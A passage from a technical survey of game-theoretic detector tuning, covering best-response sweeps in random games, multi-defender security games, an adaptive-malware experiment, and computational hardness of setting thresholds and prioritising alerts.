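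Damping also can't help in the three-level game, because the game has no pure equilibrium. A later section describes methods that average over past play to look for a mixed equilibrium instead.

### Malware and a detector in alternation

In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) measured what happens when malware and a detector adapt to each other. Most earlier studies of self-adapting malware tested it against a detector that never changed. Luo ran both sides on a cluster of virtual machines isolated from other networks. The detector learns how programs on a machine normally behave and looks for departures from that behaviour. In the stricter tests, a patrol searched each machine every 90 seconds and stopped any malware it identified, and a separate scan deleted suspicious files. Luo judged each malware variant by how long it survived and how many tasks it finished.

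Luo first improved the detector against one adaptive malware program. The detection rate barely changed, from 94% for the first version to 93% for the fourth. The false-alarm rate fell from 92% to 3.84% on machines that were new to the detector. Luo emphasises the 3.84% figure, but across all harmless events in the main test the rate fell only from 52% to 25%.

Luo then let the malware vary over four rounds:

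| Round | Defence | Variants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary rules and blacklists | 12 combinations of variant and defence level | no alerts, all survived |
| 2 | patrols and file scans | 9 | none survived |
| 3 | patrols, with the file scan delayed | 8 | the longest-lived lasted 468 seconds |
| 4 | patrols and one file scan, in ten-minute runs | 8, with three runs each | one survived all three runs, one survived two, six survived none |

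The first round fits the theory well. A detector that misses the current attack gives the attacker no reason to change, so the sweep doesn't start. The third round showed that the malware could vary its timing only within limits fixed elsewhere in its design. For the fourth round, Luo removed one of these limits and also let the variants differ in how they installed themselves. The variant that survived all three runs finished its tasks and escaped all six patrols in each run. Like the password guesser who slows down to stay below the threshold, it gave up speed to escape detection. It took about 122 steps in ten minutes, roughly a quarter of the pace of the unmodified version, which took 147 in the three minutes before the detector stopped it.

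The rounds only loosely resemble best responses. The last three each compared only eight or nine variants, and the best of these may be far from the best possible attack. Luo writes that blind selection found the two weaknesses that an analysis of the detector had predicted. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Luo had decided which features could vary and the successful variant combined all the changes on the list. With only three runs per variant, chance could also have had a large effect on the results, and the same person built both the malware and the detector.

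Luo also concludes that the contest has an equilibrium that favours the defender. The experiment can't show this, because it ends after an attacker's move. The surviving variant had faced only one file scan per run, and Luo had identified but not tested a change to the defence that might stop it.

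## How often sweeps settle, and what changes with more players

An alternating sweep settles in case A of the Gaussian-score game but can cycle in case B, and it always cycles in the three-level game. A few hand-picked games can't show which outcome is typical, so game theorists fill payoff tables with random numbers and calculate how often a sweep reaches a pure equilibrium.

Karelas and colleagues do this for two players with $n$ strategies each. They draw payoffs independently from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and every strategy has exactly one best response. The arrows from each strategy to the opponent's best response depend only on how payoffs rank, so the choice of distribution makes no difference. If the two players' payoffs are also independent of each other, every pattern of arrows is equally likely, and the probability that a random game's arrows have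 some property is the share of all possible patterns that have it.

### Equilibria and loops in random games

With independent payoffs, a given pair of strategies is a pure equilibrium if each strategy is the best of that player's $n$ options against the other. The chance of this is $1/n^2$, and there are $n^2$ pairs, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average, but some games have several and about 37% of large games have none.

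In a random zero-sum game, one table of numbers gives the first player's payoffs and, with the sign reversed, the second player's. A pair is an equilibrium if its number is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. Among the $2n-1$ numbers in that row and column, it must therefore rank exactly in the middle, with the rest of the column below it and the rest of the row above it. The chance of this is $((n-1)!)^2/(2n-1)!$, so the average number of pure equilibria is

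$$n^2\cdot\frac{((n-1)!)^2}{(2n-1)!}=\frac{(n!)^2}{(2n-1)!}.$$

Alan Goldman derived this formula in 1957. It gives 0.3 for $n=3$ and about 0.0001 for $n=10$. A zero-sum game without ties can't have two pure equilibria, so these are also the chances that a game has a pure equilibrium.

In a common-interest game, both players receive the same payoff. A cell in the payoff table is an equilibrium if its payoff is the highest in both its row and its column, so the cell with the highest payoff in the table is always one. On average there are $n^2/(2n-1)$ equilibria, or roughly $n/2$.

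An equilibrium can exist without a sweep finding it. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, derived the exact probability that a sweep from a random start reaches one when payoffs are independent. For large $n$ it is about $\sqrt{\pi/n}$. The table compares the results:

| Strategies per player | Zero-sum: an equilibrium exists | Independent: an equilibrium exists | Independent: a sweep reaches one | Common interest: average number of equilibria |
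|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 79% | 77% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 67% | 48% | 5.3 |
| 100 | practically never | 64% | 17% | 50.3 |

Sweeps miss equilibria because they get caught in longer loops. Karelas and colleagues show that a large game with independent payoffs has on average about $1/\ell$ loops that use $\ell$ strategies of each player. Equilibria are the case $\ell=1$, so there is about one on average. The length of the longest loop grows like $\sqrt n$. Large zero-sum games have the same averages for every fixed $\ell>1$ but lack equilibria, so almost every sweep cycles. Common-interest games have no loops with $\ell>1$, because every move raises the payoff that both players share.

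A sweep reaches its final loop or equilibrium quickly. When each player has 100 strategies and payoffs are independent, an approximation from Heinrich and colleagues gives it about an 86% chance of getting there within 28 steps.

### What random payoffs leave out

Threshold games differ from games with random payoffs because neighbouring thresholds have similar false-alarm costs, and every threshold above an attack's intensity misses it. In a large random game, about 37% of strategies are never a best response. By contrast, in the game of Lisý and colleagues, every attack intensity is the attacker's best response to the threshold equal to it, as long as rewards rise with intensity.

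This structure can make loops longer than in a random game, where payoffs are drawn independently. The loop in the three-level game contains all six strategies, which happens in only about 1.6% of random games of that size. When the defender undercuts the attack one grid step at a time, doubling the number of thresholds roughly doubles the loop's length, whereas doubling the number of strategies in a random game lengthens the longest loop by only about 40%.

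The game's structure can also help sweeps settle. When detection is certain and stronger attacks never do less damage, a sweep settles whenever a pure equilibrium exists, barring ties. In a random game with 100 strategies per player, a pure equilibrium usually exists, but the sweep usually doesn't reach it. If false alarms carry no penalty, the lowest threshold is part of a pure equilibrium however many thresholds there are, even when the game is zero-sum. Random zero-sum games with 100 strategies per player almost never have a pure equilibrium.

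The results also depend heavily on how the two players' payoffs are related. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, start with independent payoffs and then, for each pair of strategies, give the second player the first player's payoff with probability $p$. For any fixed $p$ above zero, the chance that a sweep reaches a pure equilibrium approaches 100% as the number of strategies grows. With 100 strategies each and $p=0.1$, their formula gives an average of about six equilibria, compared with one when payoffs are independent. They also cite a result by Rinott and Scarsini that the number of equilibria goes to zero when payoffs are negatively correlated.

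A detector's payoffs fit neither model well. Catching an attack hurts the attacker and helps the defender, but false alarms affect only the defender. To know whether a sweep will settle, an operator has to examine the actual payoffs, for example with the conditions for a pure equilibrium given earlier. The frequencies in random games do show that an operator should not assume convergence in a game with many strategies without a specific reason, such as a potential function.

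### The order of moves

With two players, the order of moves doesn't affect where a best-response sweep ends. If a random draw picks the same player twice in a row, that player is already playing a best response and doesn't switch. Heinrich and colleagues note that a random order therefore only slows the sweep, by a factor of two on average.

With three or more players, the order in which they move can decide whether the sweep settles. In a three-player example from Heinrich and colleagues, two players keep responding to each other and cycle through four states. The third player could break the cycle from at least one of these states, but in a fixed order it never gets a turn there. In a random order it eventually does, and the sweep reaches the game's only pure equilibrium.

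Heinrich and colleagues prove that a sweep in fixed order almost never reaches a pure equilibrium in a large random game. Let $q$ be the number of possible combinations of actions by all players except the one with the most actions. The chance of reaching an equilibrium shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt q$, so it approaches zero as the number of players grows, or as at least two players get more and more actions.

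In *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) prove that in games with many players who have two actions each, a random-order sweep almost always finds an equilibrium if there is one. Heinrich and colleagues conjecture that the same is true with more actions, as long as there are at least three players. In their simulations, random-order sweeps reached an equilibrium in about 63% of such games, close to the share of large games that have one.

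They also tried schedules between the two extremes, in which a random sequence of turns repeats forever. With longer sequences, sweeps reached equilibria more often, but the successful sweeps took more steps on average.

Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues also allow ties. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a player gets the same payoff from both actions. An indifferent player has no reason to move, so ties create more equilibria, about $(1+\alpha)^N$ with $N$ players. For 20 players this is about 7 if $\alpha=0.1$ and about 3,300 if $\alpha=0.5$. With many players, the sweep almost always settles if $\alpha$ is positive and below about 0.68. When $\alpha$ is at least 1/2, however, there can be equilibria that the sweep can't reach from its starting point.

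### Smaller improvements can work better

Even with two players, a sweep can escape most loops if the players don't always choose the best response. *When "Better" Is Better Than "Best"* (Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza, 2020) studies a process in which a randomly chosen player switches to a random strategy that improves its payoff. In large random games with independent payoffs, this process almost always reaches a pure equilibrium if one exists, while best-response play almost always gets stuck in a loop.

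A best-response loop through four states traps players who always choose their best move, even if other profitable moves lead out of it. Players who make random improvements are trapped only if no profitable move leads out of the four states. In each row and column of the loop, the loop's two states must therefore be the two best of all $n$ for the player who can move along that row or column. With ten strategies per player, a random game has on average 0.4 four-state best-response loops, but fewer than 0.0005 four-state traps for players who make random improvements.

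This advantage doesn't apply to the threshold games described so far. The three-level game has no pure equilibrium to find. Where detection is certain and a pure equilibrium exists, best responses already reach it, apart from ties. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the search takes.

### One defender with several detectors

An organisation usually runs more than one detector, and a simple way to set them is to sweep through them, tuning one threshold at a time while holding the others fixed. We can treat each detector as a player whose strategy is its threshold. All the players have the same loss, which is the defender's total, so this is a common-interest game. The total has to include the attacker's reaction, so the defender works out where the attacker would strike after each possible change. Every change the defender makes then lowers the total loss, and with finitely many thresholds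 the sweep must stop.

It can stop at a poor point. In an invented example, a defender protects two systems, and an attacker who sees both thresholds attacks the system with the higher miss rate. A missed attack does damage of 10. Each detector has two possible thresholds. The high one misses half of all attacks and costs 0.5 in false alarms, while the low one misses a tenth and costs 1.5. The defender's total expected costs are:

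| | Second system: high threshold | Second system: low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **First system: high threshold** | 6 | 7 |
| **First system: low threshold** | 7 | 4 |

With two high thresholds, the expected damage is 5 and false alarms add 1, for a total loss of 6. If the defender lowers one threshold, the attacker switches to the other system, so the damage stays at 5, false alarms add 2, and the total rises to 7. If both thresholds are low, the damage falls to 1 and false alarms add 3, for a total of 4. A defender who starts with two high thresholds and tests one change at a time never gets to 4, because lowering either threshold alone increases the loss.

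The order of tuning doesn't matter at 6, but it does for a defender who starts with one high and one low threshold. Tuning the high-threshold detector first leads to 4, and tuning the other first leads to 6.

Trying pairs of changes solves this example but not one with three such systems. There, the total is 6.5 if all thresholds are high, 7.5 after one change, 8.5 after two and 5.5 after all three. The total falls only if the defender changes all three thresholds at once, and the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of detectors.

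Such stopping points are common in random common-interest games. Two detectors with 100 thresholds each and random shared costs would have about 50 on average, and usually only one of them has the lowest cost. Sweeps also stop after few steps. According to Karelas and colleagues, a large game with $n$ thresholds per detector has on average about $2n/k!$ best-response paths with $k$ steps. Even with a million thresholds per detector, this falls below one at ten steps. Real detectors' costs are smoother than random numbers, so they probably have fewer stopping points, but the two-system example has one despite its perfectly regular costs.

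If the defender ignores the attacker's reaction, the sweep never stops. Suppose the defender resets both thresholds after each attack to minimise the loss from that attack. It sets a low threshold on the system under attack and a high one on the other, for a loss of 3. The attacker moves to the other system and the loss rises to 7. The defender swaps the thresholds, the attacker moves back, and the loss keeps alternating between 3 and 7.

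### Several independent defenders

Now suppose the two systems have different owners, each of whom counts only the damage and false alarms on their own system. If both thresholds are high, the attacker picks a system at random, and each owner's expected loss is 3. An owner who switches to the low threshold cuts their loss to 1.5, because the attack moves to the neighbour, whose loss rises to 5.5. The neighbour then lowers their threshold too, and each owner's loss becomes 2. The total is 4, which is the outcome the single defender missed when tuning one detector at a time. The two owners reach it because neither counts the damage that moves to the other.

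The same disregard can also make both owners worse off. Suppose false alarms at the low threshold cost 2.75 per system instead of 1.5. Each owner still prefers the low threshold whatever the other chooses, so each ends up with a cost of 3.25, compared with 3 if both kept the high threshold.

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) studies this displacement of attacks more generally. Each defender chooses the probability $q$ of protecting a target, at a cost of $c\,q$. The attacker sees these probabilities and attacks the least protected target, breaking ties at random. The owner of the attacked target suffers an additional loss of $v$ only if the target is unprotected.

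At an equilibrium, all owners must protect their targets with equal probability, because the owner of a better-protected target faces no attack and could save money by protecting it slightly less. If the probabilities are equal but below 1, any owner can avoid the attack by protecting slightly more than the others. The only possible equilibrium is therefore full protection, where each owner pays $c$. If $v$ is less than $c$, an owner would rather give up protection and accept the loss, so there is no equilibrium.

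The game has no equilibrium in that case, even though the defenders already randomise. Nash's theorem doesn't apply because the attacker moves after seeing the probabilities, and a tiny change in one of them can redirect the attack from one defender to another. Lou and colleagues point out that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists if the attacker chooses at the same time as the defenders.

A sweep among such defenders resembles the undercutting between attacker and defender, except that the levels rise. Suppose two defenders each lose 2 from a successful attack, full protection costs 3, and each can change its probability of protecting its target in steps of 10 percentage points. Starting from zero, each raises its protection above the other's until one reaches 60%. Going to 70% would cost the other 2.1, more than the 2 it would lose from an attack, so it drops its protection to zero. Its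 rival then needs only 10% to stay better protected, and the cycle repeats.

When each defender has $k$ targets, an equilibrium exists only if $v$ is at least $kc$, and again everyone protects everything. This can be wasteful. Suppose five defenders have four targets each, a successful attack causes a loss of $v = 10$, and protecting a target costs $c = 1$. The defenders spend 20 to prevent a single loss of 10, so a single owner of all 20 targets would leave them unprotected. With twelve targets per defender, there is no equilibrium. In the closest approximation, everyone protects each target with probability 10/12, and a defender could gain up to 0.33 by deviating.

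Lou and colleagues find that the waste in this model grows in proportion to the number of defenders. In a more general version, where an attack may also hurt the owner of a protected target, the ratio of the actual outcome to the best possible one usually stays below a fixed limit.

With several defenders, the usual rule that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour can also lead to a contradiction. In an example from Lou and colleagues, two defenders each have an unprotected target, and each assumes that the attacker will choose the other's. Both conclude that they need no protection, but one of them must be wrong. Lou and colleagues therefore have the attacker choose at random. This removes the contradiction, but a best strategy may again not exist. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) shows that this can happen even with a single defender.

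If a successful attack can spread from one target to another, as failures do in a power grid, protecting a target also benefits its neighbours, so defenders have a reason to protect too little as well as too much. In computations on synthetic networks and real power grids, Lou and colleagues found that the balance depends on how easily failures spread. When failures spread easily, dividing a system among a moderate number of defenders led to much too little protection, while dividing it among many could bring the outcome close to the best possible. When failures spread less easily, more defenders led to more overprotection.

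In spear-phishing, an attacker sends deceptive e-mails to the users who offer the best mix of access and likely success, so a stricter threshold for one user can displace attacks onto others. *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik, 2016) models users who independently choose the thresholds of their own e-mail filters. In its short-term model, the attacker sees the thresholds before choosing targets, and an equilibrium may not exist. In its long-term model, everyone chooses at the same time, and an equilibrium always exists. In both models, any equilibrium is unique and gives the users the lowest possible total loss. Having several defenders therefore does not always lead to overprotection.

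When everyone chooses at the same time, selfish choices needn't be wasteful. If each user's cost depends only on their own threshold and on how often the attacker targets them, then for any fixed pattern of attacks, users who minimise their own costs also minimise the total, exactly as a single defender in charge of every filter would. In the two-system example with false alarms at 2.75, if the attacker chooses each system half the time and can't see the thresholds, lowering a threshold reduces its owner's expected damage by 2 but adds 2.25 in false alarms. Both owners therefore keep the high threshold, and the total stays at 6 instead of rising to 6.5.

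## What goes wrong when the action sets grow combinatorially

A defender with two or three systems can compare every combination of thresholds. With 18 systems, each with a detector that has ten possible thresholds, there are $10^{18}$ combinations. If an attacker can strike any group of the 18 systems at once, it has $2^{18}$ options, or 262,144, including attacking nothing. Each additional system multiplies the defender's options by ten and doubles the attacker's.

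This growth causes four problems. The payoff table becomes too large to write down, and a single best response can be too hard to compute. Sweeps can take exponentially many steps, and it may be impossible to check whether a proposed equilibrium really is one.

### Payoff tables too large to write down

The table for the 18 detectors would have about $2.6\times10^{23}$ entries. A computer filling in a billion entries per second would take about eight million years. The linear programs from earlier sections are also too large to solve, because they include a probability for every combination of thresholds and a condition for every attack.

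McCann and Dahan (2023) face the same obstacle in *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, where a defender places sensors of differing accuracy in a network. There are about 9 billion ways to place five different sensors at 100 locations. An attacker who can hit up to five of 100 components has about 79 million plans.

A large number of strategies doesn't by itself make a game hard to solve. A program doesn't need the whole payoff table if it can compute any entry on demand, and many strategies may be redundant. Dritsoula and colleagues, for example, reduced $2^{|V|}$ classifiers to at most $|V|+1$ thresholds. The harder question is whether the players can find best responses without checking every option.

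### Attacks on several systems at once

Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, study a defender with one detector on each of several computer systems. The defender's choice of threshold for system $s$ fixes its miss rate $f_s$, the probability that the detector misses an attack there. The attacker sees all the thresholds and picks a set $A$ of systems to attack. The detectors err independently, and a single alarm is enough for the defender to stop the whole attack. The expected damage, which is also the attacker's payoff, is

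$$D(A)\prod_{s\in A} f_s,$$

where $D(A)$ is the damage if the attack goes undetected. The defender loses this amount plus the cost of false alarms on all systems.

Each additional target increases the possible damage but also exposes the attack to another detector. Adding a system whose detector has a miss rate of 1/2 helps the attacker only if it more than doubles the damage. Whether it does depends on which other systems the attacker has chosen, because the damage from different systems can overlap. For example, hacking two sensors on the same water pipe does little more harm than hacking one.

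Laszka and colleagues prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard. No algorithm can therefore always find it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Their proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network contains $k$ nodes with no link between any two of them (an independent set).

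The proof turns each node of a network into a system with a miss rate of $e^{-1/k}$, so an attack on $n$ systems goes undetected with probability $e^{-n/k}$. The damage is $n$ if no two of the attacked systems share a link, and smaller otherwise, so the attacker's payoff is at most $n\,e^{-n/k}$. This bound peaks at $n=k$, where it equals $k/e$, so an attack can achieve a payoff of $k/e$ only if it hits exactly $k$ systems with no links between them. Anyone who could quickly find the best attack could therefore quickly tell whether the network has an independent set of size $k$.

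The damage function in this proof violates the model's assumption that adding a target never reduces the damage. Laszka and colleagues put the systems in an arbitrary order and count only the attacked systems that have no link to an earlier attacked one. An attack on two unlinked systems therefore does damage of 2, but adding an earlier system linked to both reduces the damage to 1.

A small change repairs the proof. Suppose every node in the network has exactly three links, a case in which the independent set problem is still NP-hard, and let the damage be the number of links that touch at least one attacked system. An attack on $n$ systems touches $3n$ links if no two of the systems are linked, and fewer otherwise. The attacker can therefore get a payoff of $3k/e$ only by attacking $k$ systems with no links between them. This damage function is also realistic, since the links could be pipes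 and the systems the sensors that monitor them.

The corners and edges of a cube form such a network. With $k=4$, each miss rate is about 78%. If the attacker picks four corners so that no two share an edge, they touch all 12 edges and the attack earns $12/e$, or about 4.41. The four corners of one face touch only eight edges, so attacking them earns 2.94. Adding a fifth corner to the best attack does no further damage and lowers the chance of escaping detection from 37% to 29%.

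### Greedy attacks

An attacker who can't check every set of systems can build one greedily, starting with the most profitable single target and repeatedly adding the system that raises the payoff most, until no addition helps.

Laszka and colleagues show that greedy search can perform very poorly. Suppose $N$ systems have no working detector and attacking each does damage of 1. Attacking one more system does damage of $N+1$, but its detector misses only one attack in $N$. Greedy search picks this system first because its payoff is $(N+1)/N$, compared with 1 for any other. Each further system then adds $1/N$, so the search adds them all and ends with a payoff of $2+1/N$. The best attack leaves out the guarded system and has a payoff of $N$. With 100 unguarded systems, greedy search gets 2.01 instead of 100. The ratio of the greedy payoff to the best payoff is below $3/N$ whenever $N$ is above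 1 (the paper's bound of $2/N$ is slightly too low), so it approaches zero as $N$ grows.

Laszka and colleagues don't attribute this to any single step, but in this example greedy search chooses the wrong target first, and it never removes a target. They also describe a search that considers each system once, comparing the gain from adding it to a small attack with the gain from removing it from a large one. That search finds the best attack in this example if $N$ is at least 4. In general, it is guaranteed to achieve a third of the best payoff only if the payoff has diminishing returns, and the attacker's payoff usually doesn't because the miss rates are multiplied together.

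Greedy search did much better in tests by Laszka and colleagues. They used a standard model of a water network with 126 nodes and 168 pipes, in which 18 pressure sensors together monitor every pipe. An attacker who takes over some of the sensors can hide burst pipes or fake them, and the damage is the number of pipes those sensors monitor. For two to ten sensors, they compared greedy search with a check of every possible attack. When all the sensors had the same miss rate, greedy search always found an attack with the best possible payoff. They then tried 1,000 sets of random miss rates for each number of sensors. Greedy search matched the best attack in at least 94.9% of cases for every number of sensors, and in the worst case it found an attack with 75% of the best payoff.

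### Setting many thresholds together

The simplest way to avoid searching $10^{18}$ combinations is to give every detector the same miss rate. Laszka and colleagues compared this with thresholds from simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse result so it doesn't get stuck. Their detector learns the short sequences of operating-system requests that programs normally make, then scores new activity by the share of its sequences that are unfamiliar. They measured its error rates on a public dataset of normal and attack records.

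In an example with three systems, the defender's loss was at least 8% higher with the best uniform setting than with the thresholds from simulated annealing. In the water network with 18 sensors, it was at least 18% higher. Tuning each detector as if its own system were the attacker's only target also led to a higher loss than simulated annealing in both cases.

The three-system example shows why uniform thresholds are wasteful. An attack on system $a$ alone does damage of 3, on $b$ alone 5 and on $c$ alone 6, while an attack on any two or all three does 7. If all three miss rates are 30%, the attacker's best choice is $c$ alone, for a payoff of 1.8. The defender can let the miss rates of $a$ and $b$ rise to 60% and 36% without giving the attacker a better option, which reduces false alarms on both.

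Laszka and colleagues prove that the same reasoning holds in general. At the best thresholds, every system is part of at least one best-response attack. If one were not, the defender could raise its threshold slightly and have fewer false alarms without giving the attacker a better attack. The best thresholds therefore leave the attacker with several equally good attacks, so it's hard to tell whether a search has found the best one.

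Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks*, apply a similar model to traffic lights. They cite a study of a Michigan road agency that runs about a hundred signals on one wireless network. An attacker who can take over up to five of 100 signals has about 79 million sets to choose from, and must also choose new timings for each signal taken over. The operator sets each detector's sensitivity in advance and retimes the remaining signals once it detects the attack. Finding the exact best strategies is again too hard, so they use heuristics.

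### Routes past visible sensors

In the network game of *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, the sensors are on the links, and the attacker can go after several targets at once. The paper's smallest example has two separate routes to two targets and one perfect sensor. The attacker can use either route, both or neither. An attack along an unwatched route gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, while one along a watched route gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. The payoffs, with the defender's first, are:

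| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No sensor** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | −2, 6 |
| **Sensor on route 1** | 1, −1 | −1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Sensor on route 2** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 | 0, 2 |

If the sensor is on route 1, the attacker uses only route 2, and the defender wants to move the sensor there. If neither route is watched, the attacker uses both, and the defender wants to place the sensor. So there is no pure equilibrium. At a mixed equilibrium, the defender watches each route half the time and the attacker always uses both. The defender then gets 0 on average, compared with −1 if the attacker can see where the sensor is.

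The number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network with 30 stages and two branches at each has more than a billion routes. An attacker who can see the sensors can still find the best one easily. The chance of getting through is the product of the miss rates along the route, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If each link has a length of $-\ln(\text{miss rate})$, the safest route is the shortest.

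For example, a route past two sensors that catch 10% and 20% of intruders has a length of 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.328, and the attacker gets through with probability 0.72. A route past one sensor that catches 25% has a length of 0.288 and a success probability of 0.75. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the best route to every target in one run, and the attacker then drops any target that isn't worth the risk.

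The paper proves that finding the best visible placement is still NP-hard for the defender, even if sensors are perfect, never raise false alarms, and all cost the same. The proof uses a network in which every target has exactly $M$ connections, some to other targets and some to private routes from the entrance. To protect a group of $r$ targets completely, the defender must watch all their connections except those inside the group. If there are $L$ links inside the group, this takes $rM-2L$ sensors, because $rM$ counts each of those links twice.

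A group with more internal links therefore needs fewer sensors than another of the same size. With $M=9$, three targets that are all linked to each other need 21 sensors, while three targets with only two links between them need 23. To protect three targets with 21 sensors, a defender must find three that are all linked to each other. For groups of any size, this search is the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

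### Routes past hidden sensors

If the defender draws a placement at random and the attacker knows only the probabilities, the shortest-path method no longer works. Suppose a route has two stages, each with a left and a right branch, and the defender puts perfect sensors on either both left branches or both right branches, each with probability 1/2. An attacker who stays on one side gets through with probability 1/2, while one who switches sides always meets a sensor.

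No set of link lengths can represent this. Each branch is open half the time, so multiplying the separate probabilities would give 1/4 for every route. The true values are 1/2 for two routes and 0 for the other two, because whenever one left branch is open, the other is too.

The paper proves that finding the attacker's best route is now NP-hard, even if the defender mixes over a short, known list of placements and the attacker chooses only one route. Finding the defender's best placement against a random attack and finding the best mix to announce are also NP-hard. The attacker can take a shortcut by finding the best routes against each placement separately and then choosing the one that does best on average. In the paper's tests on small networks, this shortcut found a best response in only 54% of cases.

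Hiding the draw could therefore also help the defender if the attacker can't work out its best response and settles for a worse attack. A defender shouldn't count on this, because NP-hardness means only that no fast method works for every network, unless P = NP. A simple method may still work for most of them. Greedy search usually found the best attack on the water sensors, even though that problem is also NP-hard.

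### Which alerts to inspect first

An operator with more alerts than it can inspect must choose which ones to check, and a strategic attacker will try to trigger the kind that nobody checks. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. An alert may mean that the employee and the patient share a surname or an address. An employee who wants to snoop can choose a patient whose record triggers a type of alert that auditors rarely inspect.

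A complete strategy for the auditor would specify which alerts to inspect for every possible combination of alert counts, and even one such strategy is too long to write down. Yan and colleagues therefore restrict the auditor to an order for inspecting the alert types and a cap on the time spent on each. They call these caps thresholds, but the caps only limit inspections and don't affect when an alarm sounds. The auditor draws the order at random and keeps the caps fixed.

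Suppose there are 12 type A alerts and five type B alerts, and the auditor has time for ten inspections. If type A comes first with no cap, all ten inspections go to type A, and an attack that triggers a type B alert escapes inspection. If type A is capped at six inspections, the auditor inspects half of the type A alerts and four of the five type B alerts. The caps prevent a common alert type from using up the whole budget, and the random order keeps attackers from knowing which type comes last.

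Four alert types have 24 possible orders, seven have 5,040, and fifteen have more than a trillion. If the caps are fixed, a linear program can find the best way to randomize over orders, but it needs a variable for each order. Finding the best caps is NP-hard even when the order is fixed. Yan and colleagues prove this by reduction from the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

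*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Laszka, 2017) considers a similar game with random orders but no caps, and also finds that computing the best strategy is NP-hard. The formula for the chance that the operator investigates an attack has exponentially many terms, but dynamic programming computes that chance in polynomial time for any one order, so the only hard part is choosing among orders.

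Yan and colleagues tested a search that starts with generous caps and shrinks them step by step. They compared its results with the true optimum in an artificial example with four alert types. With a suitable step size, the search tested only about 2.5% of the possible combinations of caps and reached about 99% of the optimal value on average. At each of the ten budgets they tried, the best mix used only four of the 24 orders. But the example is small, and the number of combinations the search may have to try before finding an improvement still doubles with each added alert type.

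### Sweeps that take exponentially long

The previous section showed that a single defender's sweep through its detectors eventually stops if it accounts for the attacker's reaction. With $10^{18}$ combinations, knowing that the sweep will stop gives little idea of how long it will take.

A sweep can change a threshold and later change it back. Suppose three detectors each have a high and a low threshold. The defender's loss is 5 if all three thresholds are high, 4 if only the third is low, 3 if only the second and third are low, 2 if all are low, and 1 if only the first and second are low. The other three combinations give a loss of 6. The sweep starts with all three thresholds high, and at each step only one change lowers the loss. It makes four changes, lowering the third threshold first and raising it again last, although the start and finish differ in only two thresholds.

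*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) studies congestion games, in which each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route to work, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. Rosenthal proved in 1973 that these are potential games, so sweeps always settle at a pure equilibrium. But Fabrikant and colleagues prove that in some of these games, reaching any equilibrium from certain starting points takes exponentially many profitable changes, whatever order the players move in.

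They also prove that finding a pure equilibrium by any method is *PLS-complete*. PLS ("polynomial local search") is a class of problems where the goal is to find a solution with no better neighbouring solution. In these problems, a computer can quickly evaluate a solution and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. A PLS-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for finding equilibria in congestion games would give a fast method for all of them.

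Some sweeps would take exponentially many steps even if someone found a fast algorithm for every problem in PLS. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) proves this for players who take turns in a fixed order and make any profitable change.

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even in simple games. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) shows that it is PLS-complete even if each player has only two strategies, each with at most five resources. The same construction applies to setting detector thresholds. Suppose each detector can have a high or low threshold and watches some of the same traffic as up to five others. Two overlapping detectors produce duplicate alarms if both thresholds are low and leave a gap if both are high, so each overlapping pair with equal settings adds a cost. If that cost varies from pair to pair but is the same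 for two high thresholds as for two low ones, finding settings that no change to a single detector can improve is PLS-complete.

This example assumes that the defender can quickly calculate its loss. In the game of Laszka and colleagues, even calculating the loss is hard, because it depends on the attacker's best response. A sweep there can be slow because it takes many steps and each step takes a long time.

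Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always help. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* shows that in congestion games it is still PLS-complete to find a state in which no player can cut their cost by some fixed factor, such as two. According to *The Computational Intractability of Not Worst Responding* (2026), it is PLS-complete in potential games even to find a state in which no player is using their worst strategy. The problem can also be hard when there are few players. *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Network Congestion Games*, by Ackermann and Skopalik, shows this for networks where each player may use only some of the roads.

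Sweeps stay short in some games. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) describes a result for games in which each player's options form a *matroid*, for example if a player may pick any three resources from a list. In these games, the number of best-response steps is at most polynomial in the number of players and resources. If all players travel between the same two points in a network, Fabrikant and colleagues find an equilibrium in polynomial time without a sweep, by computing a minimum-cost flow for all players together.

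These hardness results concern the worst case and rely on carefully constructed games. In the random common-interest games of the previous section, sweeps stopped after a few steps. But an operator whose sweep runs for a long time can't tell whether it is about to settle. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium that a sweep can reach from a given starting point is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

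### False equilibria

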